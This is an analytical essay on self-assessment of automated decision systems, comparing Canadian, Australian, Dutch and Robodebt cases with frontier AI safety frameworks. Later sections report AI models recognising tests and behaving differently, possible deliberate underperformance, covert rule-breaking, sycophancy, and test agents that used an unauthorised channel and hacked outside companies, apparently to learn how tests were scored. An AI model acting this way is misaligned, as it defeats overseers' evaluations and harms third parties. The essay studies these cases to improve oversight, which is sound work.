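The people who complete the form usually want the system to go ahead, so self-interest may affect their answers. In the staff report *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, which does not represent the government's official view, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies note that project leads complete and release the assessment themselves, so outside validation would help the public. They add that departments were not asked to justify automating a decision, although the popularity of automation had made it attractive whether or not there was a clear need.

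An inexpensive way to test for self-interest would be to check the direction of the mistakes. Departments that merely lacked knowledge would score some systems too high and others too low, while departments that wanted approval would mostly score them too low. Independent experts could score twenty systems again without seeing the departments' answers, then compare the results.

Some mistakes come from vague wording. The directive used to cover software that would "recommend or make" a decision about a client. Bitar and colleagues report that "recommend" caused confusion because it suggested that software with a smaller part in the decision was exempt. The government had meant to include even a program that reads the text in a client's documents. An official could misread this honestly, but the misreading also saved work, which probably made it easier to believe. The directive also required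 a "meaningful explanation" of decisions without defining the term, so one department might explain much more than another.

In other cases the department may not know enough. The government advises departments to complete the form with a team from several disciplines, and to consult lawyers, privacy officials and diversity specialists. A small agency may not have all of these people to spare. Some departments may not have known about the rules. Bitar and colleagues give this as one possible reason so few assessments had appeared when they wrote, along with the pandemic and the exclusion of older systems. A government briefing for 2019–20 had counted more than 300 AI projects at various stages, though many would have fallen outside the directive.

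Some departments published their assessments only after the system was in use, which the rules did not clearly forbid at the time. An assessment at that stage can still inform the public, but it can hardly change the design. Even a final assessment shortly before launch comes after the department has signed contracts and trained staff, so the first version, done at the start of design, is more likely to make a difference.

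Finally, there may be nobody to contradict a wrong answer. The Treasury Board Secretariat is responsible for overseeing compliance, and the consequences of a breach can range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals. When Bitar and colleagues wrote, the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under the directive. Perhaps no department had deserved it, but that would have been hard to know with so few assessments and no independent checks.

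Some of these causes are easier to remove than others. Officials have used the directive's scheduled reviews to clarify its scope and to require publication before launch, and departments can hire or borrow expertise. But self-interest and the lack of an independent challenger both follow from letting the department assess itself, so rewriting the questions will not remove them. The Dutch group sessions reduce the problem a little because one participant may object to another's answer, though the participants may still all work for the organisation that wants the algorithm.

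### When the company also writes the questions

A Canadian department at least has to answer questions that somebody else wrote, whereas a frontier developer judges its model against thresholds it set itself. We would trust a department's score less if it could choose its own questions and move the boundary between impact levels II and III.

The published safety frameworks give some idea of how developers use this freedom. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge. For each score, the researchers quoted the relevant passage, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements.

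Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have improved substantially by copying each other. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest for governance, at 20% and 75%. Other industries already use boards, auditors and risk officers, so companies can appoint them without waiting for new science.

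All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Companies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. A company could instead state the highest probability it would tolerate of its model contributing to a disaster of a certain size. It could then choose a test result that would signal danger, and say how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches that result. An outsider could check each of these steps, and would notice if the company later raised the acceptable risk.

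This is the same problem as Canada's "meaningful explanation", except that a developer can clear it up by itself at any time and may benefit from not doing so. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Precise promises make a company easier to fine, so a law like this could discourage precision unless it also sets some minimum content.

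Most of the companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. They tend to test for listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and give no process for finding others. Selbst found a similar limit in Canada's closed questions. The companies also had little to offer against loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, and mostly described research they hoped to do. The science may not yet support more than that, and a company that admits this is more useful to outsiders than one that invents a safeguard.

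Several companies judge risk partly by comparison with competitors, which a benefits agency cannot do because it has none. Suppose company A releases a model because it adds little to the danger of company B's model, which is already available. Company B then uses the same reasoning about A's model when it releases its next one. Each step looks small, and neither company breaks its own rules, but the total risk keeps growing.

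The companies also showed little sign of having anyone whose job was to challenge their colleagues. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, and three other companies scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who made the final decision or who could veto it. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left companies free to decide later about important steps such as pausing development.

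Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not what they do, and a company could follow good practices that it never published. A score of 34% is therefore not a measure of how safe a company is. They mostly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They also based their criteria on a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study, so the people who set this test have an interest in it too. The frameworks also change. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which dropped a pledge to pause, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

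Still, even a generous reader would struggle to predict from these documents how a company would respond to a worrying test result. Some of the revised frameworks had become weaker or less specific, and without a published list of changes and reasons, an outsider could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or lowered its standards. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own practices than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

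Three of the five causes in the Canadian record are plainly present in frontier AI: vague wording, the lack of a challenger, and the interest in approval. Late timing is partly present, because companies often promise to develop a safeguard later instead of specifying it in advance. Missing expertise is the weakest match. Frontier developers employ many of the people who know most about these models, and they more often struggle because nobody yet knows how to measure something.

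### Models that rate their makers' progress

A developer assessing itself can also use its own models to do part of the assessing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings.

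This measurement is important because developers treat the automation of AI research as a dangerous capability. Using a model to make the measurement is understandable. People would need a great deal of time to review all of a large company's work and decide who led each part, and a model can apply the same instructions to thousands of tasks.

But the model may share the mistakes of the system it is rating. If Claude tends to overestimate how much a plan written by Claude contributed to a project, the ratings will be too high throughout, and collecting more of them will not help. It is less clear whether Anthropic benefits from a high figure, which could impress customers and investors but could also bring stricter safeguards or more attention from regulators. The growth from 1% to 26% is probably too large to be only a rating error, especially if the same method produced both figures, but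 the exact level is less certain than the increase.

Anthropic deserves some credit for saying how it made the ratings, since otherwise outsiders would not know to ask. The next step would be for outsiders to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's answers. If their ratings closely matched the model's, the company could keep using its models for the rest.

### What insiders are good for

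Self-assessment is still useful, because insiders usually know the most about a system and can change it while changes are still easy. For example, peer reviewers of Canada's visa software suggested that the department try more complex kinds of model, which might have predicted more accurately. The department kept its decision tree because it wanted to be able to explain the results. Unlike the reviewers, it had to answer to applicants. An outsider with the power to impose a more complex model could have made the system worse overall, even if its predictions became more accurate.

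Companies' own tests can also lead to costly decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model sometimes did things in internal tests that it had no permission to do. An outside evaluator with a few days of access might have missed this, because such behaviour can take many long tasks to appear.

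OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests, which is good evidence against the claim that self-assessment is only for show. No Canadian department is known to have gone that far on the basis of its questionnaire alone.

It is weaker evidence that companies will generally stop when they should. We hear about the models a company holds back, but not about the worrying results it explained away before a release. To judge how well OpenAI's process works, an outsider would need records that only OpenAI has, showing how many models had behaved similarly, what the company did about each, and how bad the results had to be before it changed its plans.

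## Which harms can be found before a system is in use, and which cannot?

An honest assessor with plenty of time can still miss a harm. A test covers one version of a system, on one set of cases, for a limited period, and the public may later meet a different version or bring different cases. Some of these gaps are easy to close, for instance by testing again after a change, but others remain however carefully the assessor works. Frontier models add another difficulty because, unlike benefits software, they can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

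### Australia's aged-care tool

When an older Australian asks for government-funded help at home, an assessor interviews them and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). According to the national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a rules-based algorithm then assigns each person a funding level. A second algorithm sets their priority in the queue. The eight levels run from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, and a mistake of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. Since 1 November 2025, the law has barred assessors and the officials who sign the decisions from changing the level, even if they think it is wrong.

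The tool took about five years to reach that point. Officials began work on a prototype in 2020 and tried it on 2,000 clients in 2021. Assessors later practised with actors playing older people. Between April and July 2023, assessors from 22 organisations used the tool for 22,002 real assessments.

That last trial aimed to collect a large and representative sample of assessments to inform the classification system, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report* (2023). It tested the questions, but it could not also have tested the finished algorithm, because its data went into designing that algorithm.

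Most assessors reported a good experience, but some wanted more room for free text, and others wanted a "not applicable" option because, for example, a blind client cannot fill in a clock face. Assessors also found it hard to test the memory and thinking of First Nations clients and of people from other language backgrounds. Fewer people from both groups, and fewer hospital patients, took part than the department had planned. According to the report, the volunteers might not represent older people in general.

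The department then hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the trial data. The review, released in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), covered the data but not the modelling. Some of the tool's standard tests, including those for depression and incontinence, had been given to fewer than 3% of participants. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect anyone's funding. The consultants had assumed that a person might still make the final decision, and said that judging whether the system could work without one was outside their scope. They also urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

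Officials told a Senate inquiry that ministers decided to remove the human override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The tool entered routine use after that decision, on 1 July 2024. Over the next year assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments, which the department used to make further changes to the algorithm. In October 2025 an updated manual told assessors not to use the override to move someone between levels, for example from level 3 to level 4.

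The system that went live therefore had a newer algorithm than the one in the trials, and assessors could no longer override its result, as they could in the trial with actors. A tool that advises an assessor can be tolerable even if it is often wrong, because the assessor corrects many of its mistakes. If nobody may correct it, the same code passes on every mistake.

The government had a serious reason for removing the override. Under the old system, people with similar needs received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved roughly 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level nationally, but as many as 60% in some states or territories. An algorithm treats the same answers the same way, but it also repeats any mistake for everyone who gives those answers.

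The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the system on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had administered it unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying *The Guardian*, reports that the government's public information gave the impression that those trials and consultations covered the current model, and that the department had held no meaningful consultation on that model.

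Anderson also described the tool as a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but he could not yet say whether it would let outside experts reproduce a result. He wanted Parliament to let the officials who sign the decisions replace any that are clinically inappropriate. The government has instead announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year.

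Nobody yet knows how often the tool is wrong. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct. Requests for review offer some evidence. Officials told the Senate inquiry that they had received around 800 requests and finished 181, of which 24 (13%) led to a different decision. According to a later count from the Aged Care Guide, reviewers changed 132 decisions and confirmed 92, so they changed 59% of the cases decided on their merits. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. People who ask for a review are likely to have stronger grounds than those who don't. Neither count separates errors in the algorithm from answers that an assessor entered wrongly.

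One case shows how the algorithm could make a mistake. Senator David Pocock told a hearing about a man with very poor sight who could find his way to the toilet because he knew his house, but couldn't see what medicines he was taking. The algorithm classed him as mobile and continent and put him on level 2, whereas Pocock thought any experienced clinician would have chosen level 4. Assessors can describe such a man in the free-text fields, which the algorithm does not read.

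Pocock also complained that nobody had given a set of the algorithm's results to independent clinicians to check. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that Blair Comley, the department's secretary, replied that he couldn't confirm clinicians had independently validated the final algorithm. Comley found it hard to say whether it was 97% the same as the tested one, but he saw no great gap between them because officials had checked the adjustments at various points.

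Checking each step is a reasonable way to develop software, and it often finds faults earlier than one large test at the end. The final test is still needed, though, because a small change to the rules can have a large effect. If a late adjustment raises the threshold for level 4 from 50 points to 52, everyone with 50 or 51 points drops a level, even though almost all the rules are the same.

With frontier AI, too, the version tested may differ from the version released. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. It came second, but the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. The result was a misleading leaderboard rather than harm to a person, but safety tests can mislead in the same way, because outside testers often receive an early version while the developer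 is still training the model. METR, for example, published a measurement of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

This gap between test and use is the least excusable. The department had the final algorithm and the stored answers of many thousands of people, and could have tested the algorithm on those answers before November 2025.

### Amsterdam's fraud model

Testing the right version would not have been enough in Amsterdam. The city built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that might contain fraud or mistakes, so that staff could investigate them. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* followed the project and described it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

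The city took unusual care, choosing a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Even so, the first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. This can happen without any data on nationality, because other facts about a person correlate with it. The developers reweighted the past cases until the difference largely disappeared.

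The city then tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias returned, but the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers. Amsterdam dropped it after spending roughly €500,000 on development and €35,000 on consultants.

The earlier correction had made the model fair for past applicants, who differed from the people applying in 2023. Past investigations are also a skewed sample, because they include only people someone chose to investigate. A city can't fully solve these problems by studying its old files and needs data on new applicants.

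The pilot's small size limits what it can show about bias. If the model had flagged a tenth of the 1,600 applications, perhaps half of those 160 flags would have been wrong. A split of 45 women and 35 men among the 80 people wrongly flagged could easily be chance. A larger pilot would have given a clearer answer but exposed more people to wrongful investigation. The city had enough evidence to stop, since the model hadn't shown the benefit that would justify the risk.

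Smart Check is probably the best public-sector example on record of a test working as it should. But the harm was found before use only if a pilot doesn't count as use, and the people the model wrongly flagged during the pilot were real applicants. Canada's directive covers such pilots, which seems a more honest way to draw the line between testing and use.

OpenAI had a similar surprise in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports good results from the company's standard tests and from a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured flattery. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

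Live data helps only if someone has thought to measure the right thing. The trial missed the problem partly because users liked the flattering version. Amsterdam's pilot succeeded because the city had decided in advance to compare wrong flags between groups.

### Models that recognise a test

Aged-care software gives the same result whether or not anyone is checking it, but the people who use it may behave differently. In the 2023 trial, no algorithm turned an assessor's answers directly into funding. One now does, so an assessor who worries about a client has a reason to choose the answers that score highest.

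A few products have behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a frontier model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because its training includes much writing about AI and many exercises that resemble tests.

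*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell records of tests from records of real use, using 1,000 conversations and tasks. The score was the chance of rating a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. The model and the people both did better on tasks where an AI system acts with tools than on ordinary chats.

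A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding a mistake or secretly breaking a rule. Its rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but its written reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it mentioned a test and more common if it did not. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

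When a model recognises that it is being tested, good behaviour is weaker evidence than misbehaviour. The developer still learns something if the model misbehaves, but can't tell from good behaviour whether it would do the same for a customer.

The problem has grown since those studies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had seen so much of this in early testing of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further work. These figures count only what models write down, so they would miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

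Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use, but models are getting better at telling the two apart. Developers can also look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test, although researchers do not yet fully understand what those signs mean. Such recognition distorts tests of ability less than tests of behaviour, because a model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Even tests of ability are not completely reliable, because a model could in principle hide an ability by failing on purpose.

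### Tests that are too short, too easy or too small

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later found a modelling problem that had made recent figures up to 20% too high.

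To estimate the length of task that a model can complete half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has too few of these for the best models. In May 2026 it could say only that an early Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, and it called measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. A model that could handle a week's work might therefore get much the same result as one that could handle a month's.

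Longer tasks would raise the ceiling for a while, but timing people on them takes a lot of skilled work. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 40 hours each and timed three people on every one, it would need 6,000 hours of that work before testing any model. Estimates for recent models suggest that the length of task they can complete doubles about every four months, so a task that is too hard today may be too easy next year.

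The aged-care trial had too few hard cases in a different sense. It included 22,002 assessments, but a test that reached fewer than 3% of participants reached at most 660 people. Fewer hospital patients took part than planned, and they often need a lot of help after they leave. A large trial can still include few of the people most likely to suffer from a mistake.

Some harms are too rare to find with any reasonable number of tests. If a harm occurs in one case in 1,000, a pilot with 1,600 cases has about an 80% chance of including at least one instance. But if a chatbot gives dangerously bad advice in one conversation in a million, 10,000 random test conversations would have only a 1% chance of including an example. If people held 100 million conversations with it every day, it would give that advice about 100 times a day.

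Developers use testers who deliberately look for a system's worst behaviour, which can reveal it much faster than random conversations. But testers look mainly where they expect trouble, so the hardest harms to find before a system is in use are rare ones that nobody has imagined.

### Harm during the test

Unlike in the cases above, danger can begin before a system reaches the public. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

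The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents had probably done it. The finding came a week after the attack ended, although OpenAI was supposed to be monitoring the agents.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR, which published an investigation in August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to get the answers. If that is right, the agents attacked because of the test itself.

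Anthropic had a similar problem. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

Neither case means that developers should stop testing for hacking ability, because a developer that doesn't test will find out what its model can do only once customers use it. But even before deployment, testing a system that can act means using it, and this can harm people who never agreed to take part. The public-sector cases show only a mild form of this risk. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check could lead to a mistaken investigation, but the system could not act outside the city's computers.

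A developer should therefore assess a dangerous test before running it, asking what the agents could reach if the barriers failed and who would notice. Early tests could use systems with no connection to the outside world, and the developer could add access only after checking that the barriers held. These precautions would make some tests less realistic, and a model might more easily recognise them as tests, which can make the results less trustworthy.

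### What helps, and what it costs

Australia's department could have checked a random sample of the IAT's decisions before removing the override. Two clinicians could have separately assessed each of 1,000 people, without seeing the algorithm's result or each other's. Complex assessments can take up to three hours, so this would have taken at most 6,000 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's time. That is a small expense compared with the A$1.5 billion the government had awarded in five-year contracts for aged-care assessments.

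The sample would have shown how often the algorithm disagreed with clinicians, and in which direction. It would also have shown how often clinicians disagreed with each other, which was the government's reason for wanting an algorithm. It could not have shown who was right, because researchers would need to follow people for months or years to see whether the help they received was enough. The article in the Hindustan Times calls this approach the gold standard and says there is no public evidence that the department used it.

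If a city investigates only the people its fraud-detection model flags, it never learns about the fraud the model missed. Investigating a random sample of unflagged applications would uncover some of that fraud, but it means asking intrusive questions of people nobody suspects. For frontier models, reviewing a random sample of real conversations avoids the problem of models recognising artificial tests. However, it reduces users' privacy somewhat and is possible only after release.

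Staged release means giving a system to a few people first and widening access if things go well. The Australian government could have removed the override in one region, or for new applicants only, and kept it elsewhere for comparison. Similar people would then have faced different rules for some months, which is awkward for a reform meant to make treatment more equal. Amsterdam's pilot was in effect a first stage. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o was one too, and it failed because the company didn't measure the right thing. Each stage also gives competitors time to catch up. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a small first group is useful only if the developer knows who is in it.

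The easiest remedy for the aged-care case is to reassess the algorithm after each change. Because the algorithm follows fixed rules, officials could run every new version on the stored answers and list each person whose level changed. Clinicians could then review a sample of those people. This method would not work for the decision to remove the override, which changed no code, so a reassessment rule would also have to cover changes in how staff use a system. Canada already requires assessments to be updated, and that duty should also apply when a final human decision is removed.

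A developer can repeat automated tests on a frontier model overnight, but tests with human experts may take weeks, and the model may change several times in that period. A sensible rule would be to repeat the automated tests after every change and bring back the experts when the scores move by more than a set amount. The developer should tell an outsider that amount in advance, so that the developer cannot quietly raise it later.

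Monitoring a system once it is running could have limited the damage in the aged-care and Hugging Face cases. People in Australia reported problems from the first months, but the Ombudsman found that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). Complaints are an imperfect guide, because the frailest people are often the least able to make them. Still, sorting complaints by type of need would have taken little effort and might have shown whether people with poor sight were complaining more than others.

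In the OpenAI case, automatic alarms for unexpected messages between agents should have gone off long before there were 70,000 messages. These alarms intrude little on privacy, since the agents work for the company and not for customers. But somebody has to read the alarms, and a warning comes late if the agents have already reached another company's systems. Monitoring works much better for harms that build up slowly or can be repaired, such as a wrong funding level, than for an attack that is over in three days.

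## What happens when an assessment or a warning says stop?

Some organisations cause harm because nobody in them knew about a danger, and others do so after somebody has found the danger, put it in writing and told colleagues. Better tests, more data or an outside expert can help in the first case, but they do little in the second, because the organisation lacks somebody who can stop it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is probably the best documented case of officials continuing a program after a warning. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates federal officials. The anti-corruption commission's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), reproduces many of the officials' emails, some timed to the minute.

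### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, could check these reports against tax records, but the tax office had only annual totals. Robodebt divided the annual total by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. If this average was higher than the reported income, the system treated the person as having hidden earnings.

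Suppose a woman picks fruit for 12 fortnights, earning A$1,300 in each. For the other 14 she earns nothing, claims unemployment benefit and correctly reports an income of zero. Her income for the year is A$15,600, an average of A$600 a fortnight. To keep the sum simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. With an income of A$600 she would lose A$250 a fortnight. Over 14 fortnights the system would calculate a debt of A$3,500, although she owes nothing.

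Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially unlikely for students, because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide.

The department asked people to prove that the average was wrong, sometimes for a year as far back as 2010–11. If they didn't, it demanded the money. In the pilot, people had not replied in 60% of cases by July 2015, and the department raised debts against them from the averaged figures. It therefore treated silence as agreement, although some of these people may have lost their payslips or not understood the letter.

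Human Services had previously used averaging only as a last resort, after staff had looked for better evidence, for instance by asking the employer. It had enough staff for about 30,000 such reviews a year. The new plan covered 866,857 cases over a few years and was expected to save about A$1.2 billion. The department could not have investigated that many cases by hand, so the savings depended on averaging.

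The department also had an early sign that averaging gave different answers. In late 2014, its staff tried it on old records and found that it increased debts by about 13%. That overall increase could hide some very large errors, since averaging makes no difference to people with steady wages.

The Robodebt scheme recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS, the Australian broadcaster. The Royal Commission called it "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

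### What officials knew before the launch

Human Services ran the payments, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. Staff from the two departments discussed the plan in October 2014. Two Social Services officials later told investigators they had thought it laughable or terrible but did not say so at the time. Human Services staff apparently came away thinking it was acceptable.

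Social Services then asked its own experts. On 7 November 2014, a policy official replied that averaging did not comply with the law, which required the department to assess income fortnight by fortnight. He couldn't see how the government could defend debts based on averaging in a tribunal. On 18 December, a department lawyer advised formally, in one sentence, that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

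A former Social Services director told the Royal Commission that the legal advice was "black and white", SBS reported. The policy advice was firm, but the lawyer had written "may not". Someone who wanted to go ahead could have read that as leaving some room, so a reviewer who thinks a plan is unlawful should probably say so plainly.

Nobody told Human Services about either piece of advice before Christmas. Meanwhile, its own staff had looked up the legislation and concluded that it allowed averaging. In December they completed a checklist attached to a draft of the proposal, answering "yes" to whether someone had assessed the legal risk and "no" to whether the plan needed legislation. The anti-corruption investigators found no evidence that any of the department's lawyers had been involved.

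In January 2015 Human Services did ask its lawyers for advice, but only on three questions, including whether it could apply a result automatically if someone failed to respond. The lawyers answered those questions but did not mention whether averaging was lawful, because nobody had asked them.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director at Human Services who had reservations about putting the plan forward without testing it with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director shared her reservations but felt pressed for time.

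Social Services finally objected in writing on 20 January 2015, telling Human Services that neither current policy nor legislation supported the proposal and that its own lawyers had confirmed this. The next day, the Human Services director drafted a reply arguing that the approach was consistent with existing debt policy. He asked two colleagues to review it, adding "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One of them replied that she didn't think there was any. Both colleagues worked on the proposal, and the lawyers who had raised the problem worked in another department.

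By then both departments knew that Social Services considered the plan unlawful. Any claim that the government did not know is hard to defend after January 2015, although some people may sincerely have believed that the Social Services lawyers were wrong.

### How the legal question disappeared

Human Services at first passed the warning up, acknowledging in a January 2015 brief for its minister that the plan would need a change of policy and possibly of the law. Changing the law meant getting a bill through the Senate, where the government lacked a majority. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, senior officials generally understood that a proposal requiring legislation was less likely to go ahead.

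On 26 February, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told her counterpart at Human Services that the government could not change how it calculated income without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, the general manager in charge of the proposal at Human Services, met two Social Services officials and told them that a revised version would not use averaging. He then had the references to averaging removed from the text and a statement added that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income, but the plan itself stayed the same.

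A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015. The document before the ministers mentioned neither averaging nor the legal advice against it.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Social Services officials. Under Australian law, an official's dishonesty can be corrupt conduct even without personal gain. The Commission was not satisfied that he had also meant to mislead the cabinet committee, because his colleagues might by then have persuaded him that the plan needed no legislation. The Royal Commission had concluded from much of the same evidence that he did mean to mislead the committee.

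The Commission concluded that Withnell probably gave up insisting on integrity out of exhaustion and a wish for a quieter life. Witnesses described a superior who bullied staff and whom few dared to contradict, and Withnell said that relentless pressure had worn him out.

In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the Australian MP Kate Chaney blamed Robodebt on a culture in which ministers and departments put budget results ahead of people, rather than on "a couple of bad actors". The Commission's account of the motive largely supports her, because another tired manager in the same job might well have done the same.

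### What officials told the Ombudsman

By the end of 2016, the press and the public were questioning the debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. In January 2017, Mark Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services, told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak". He urged the department to get advice from the government's outside solicitors, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023).

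The Ombudsman asked Social Services for any legal advice it had. The Royal Commission found that the department sent a document combining the 2014 advice with newer, more favourable advice, and falsely said that the older advice concerned a different proposal. The department left out the lawyers' original instructions, which would have shown that the proposals were the same.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law. Human Services, which had paused it in January to make improvements, then resumed it. In September 2019, almost five years after the first written warning, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. The system stopped shortly afterwards.

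The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, which it also classed as serious corrupt conduct. Wilson was the official who had insisted in 2015 on no change without legislation, and the Commission accepted that Withnell's changes had misled her at the time. The Commission cleared the other four people, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it did not have enough evidence that would be admissible in a criminal court.

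### What a form could have done

A compulsory impact assessment probably would not have stopped Robodebt. Human Services already had a checklist with the right question on it, and somebody gave the wrong answer. The people who knew about the legal advice in February 2015 had an interest in keeping it out of the proposal, and they would have had the same interest in keeping it out of a longer form.

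A form would still have helped a little. If the rules had required the department to attach all legal advice and publish the result, Withnell would have had to conceal a document as well as change some sentences, and more people would have had a chance to notice. A welfare lawyer might also have read the published form and could have spotted the mistake in a few minutes. The official who answered "no" on the December checklist may have made an honest mistake. If so, requiring a lawyer to answer that question would have corrected it.

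The more useful lesson is about who controlled the information. The cabinet committee could have refused the plan, but ministers relied on a document that the plan's supporters had written. The Ombudsman could demand explanations but relied on officials to answer truthfully. The lawyers had the right answer but no way to get it to the committee or the Ombudsman. An easy remedy would be to send the full text of any warning, rather than a summary, straight to the person who makes the final decision.

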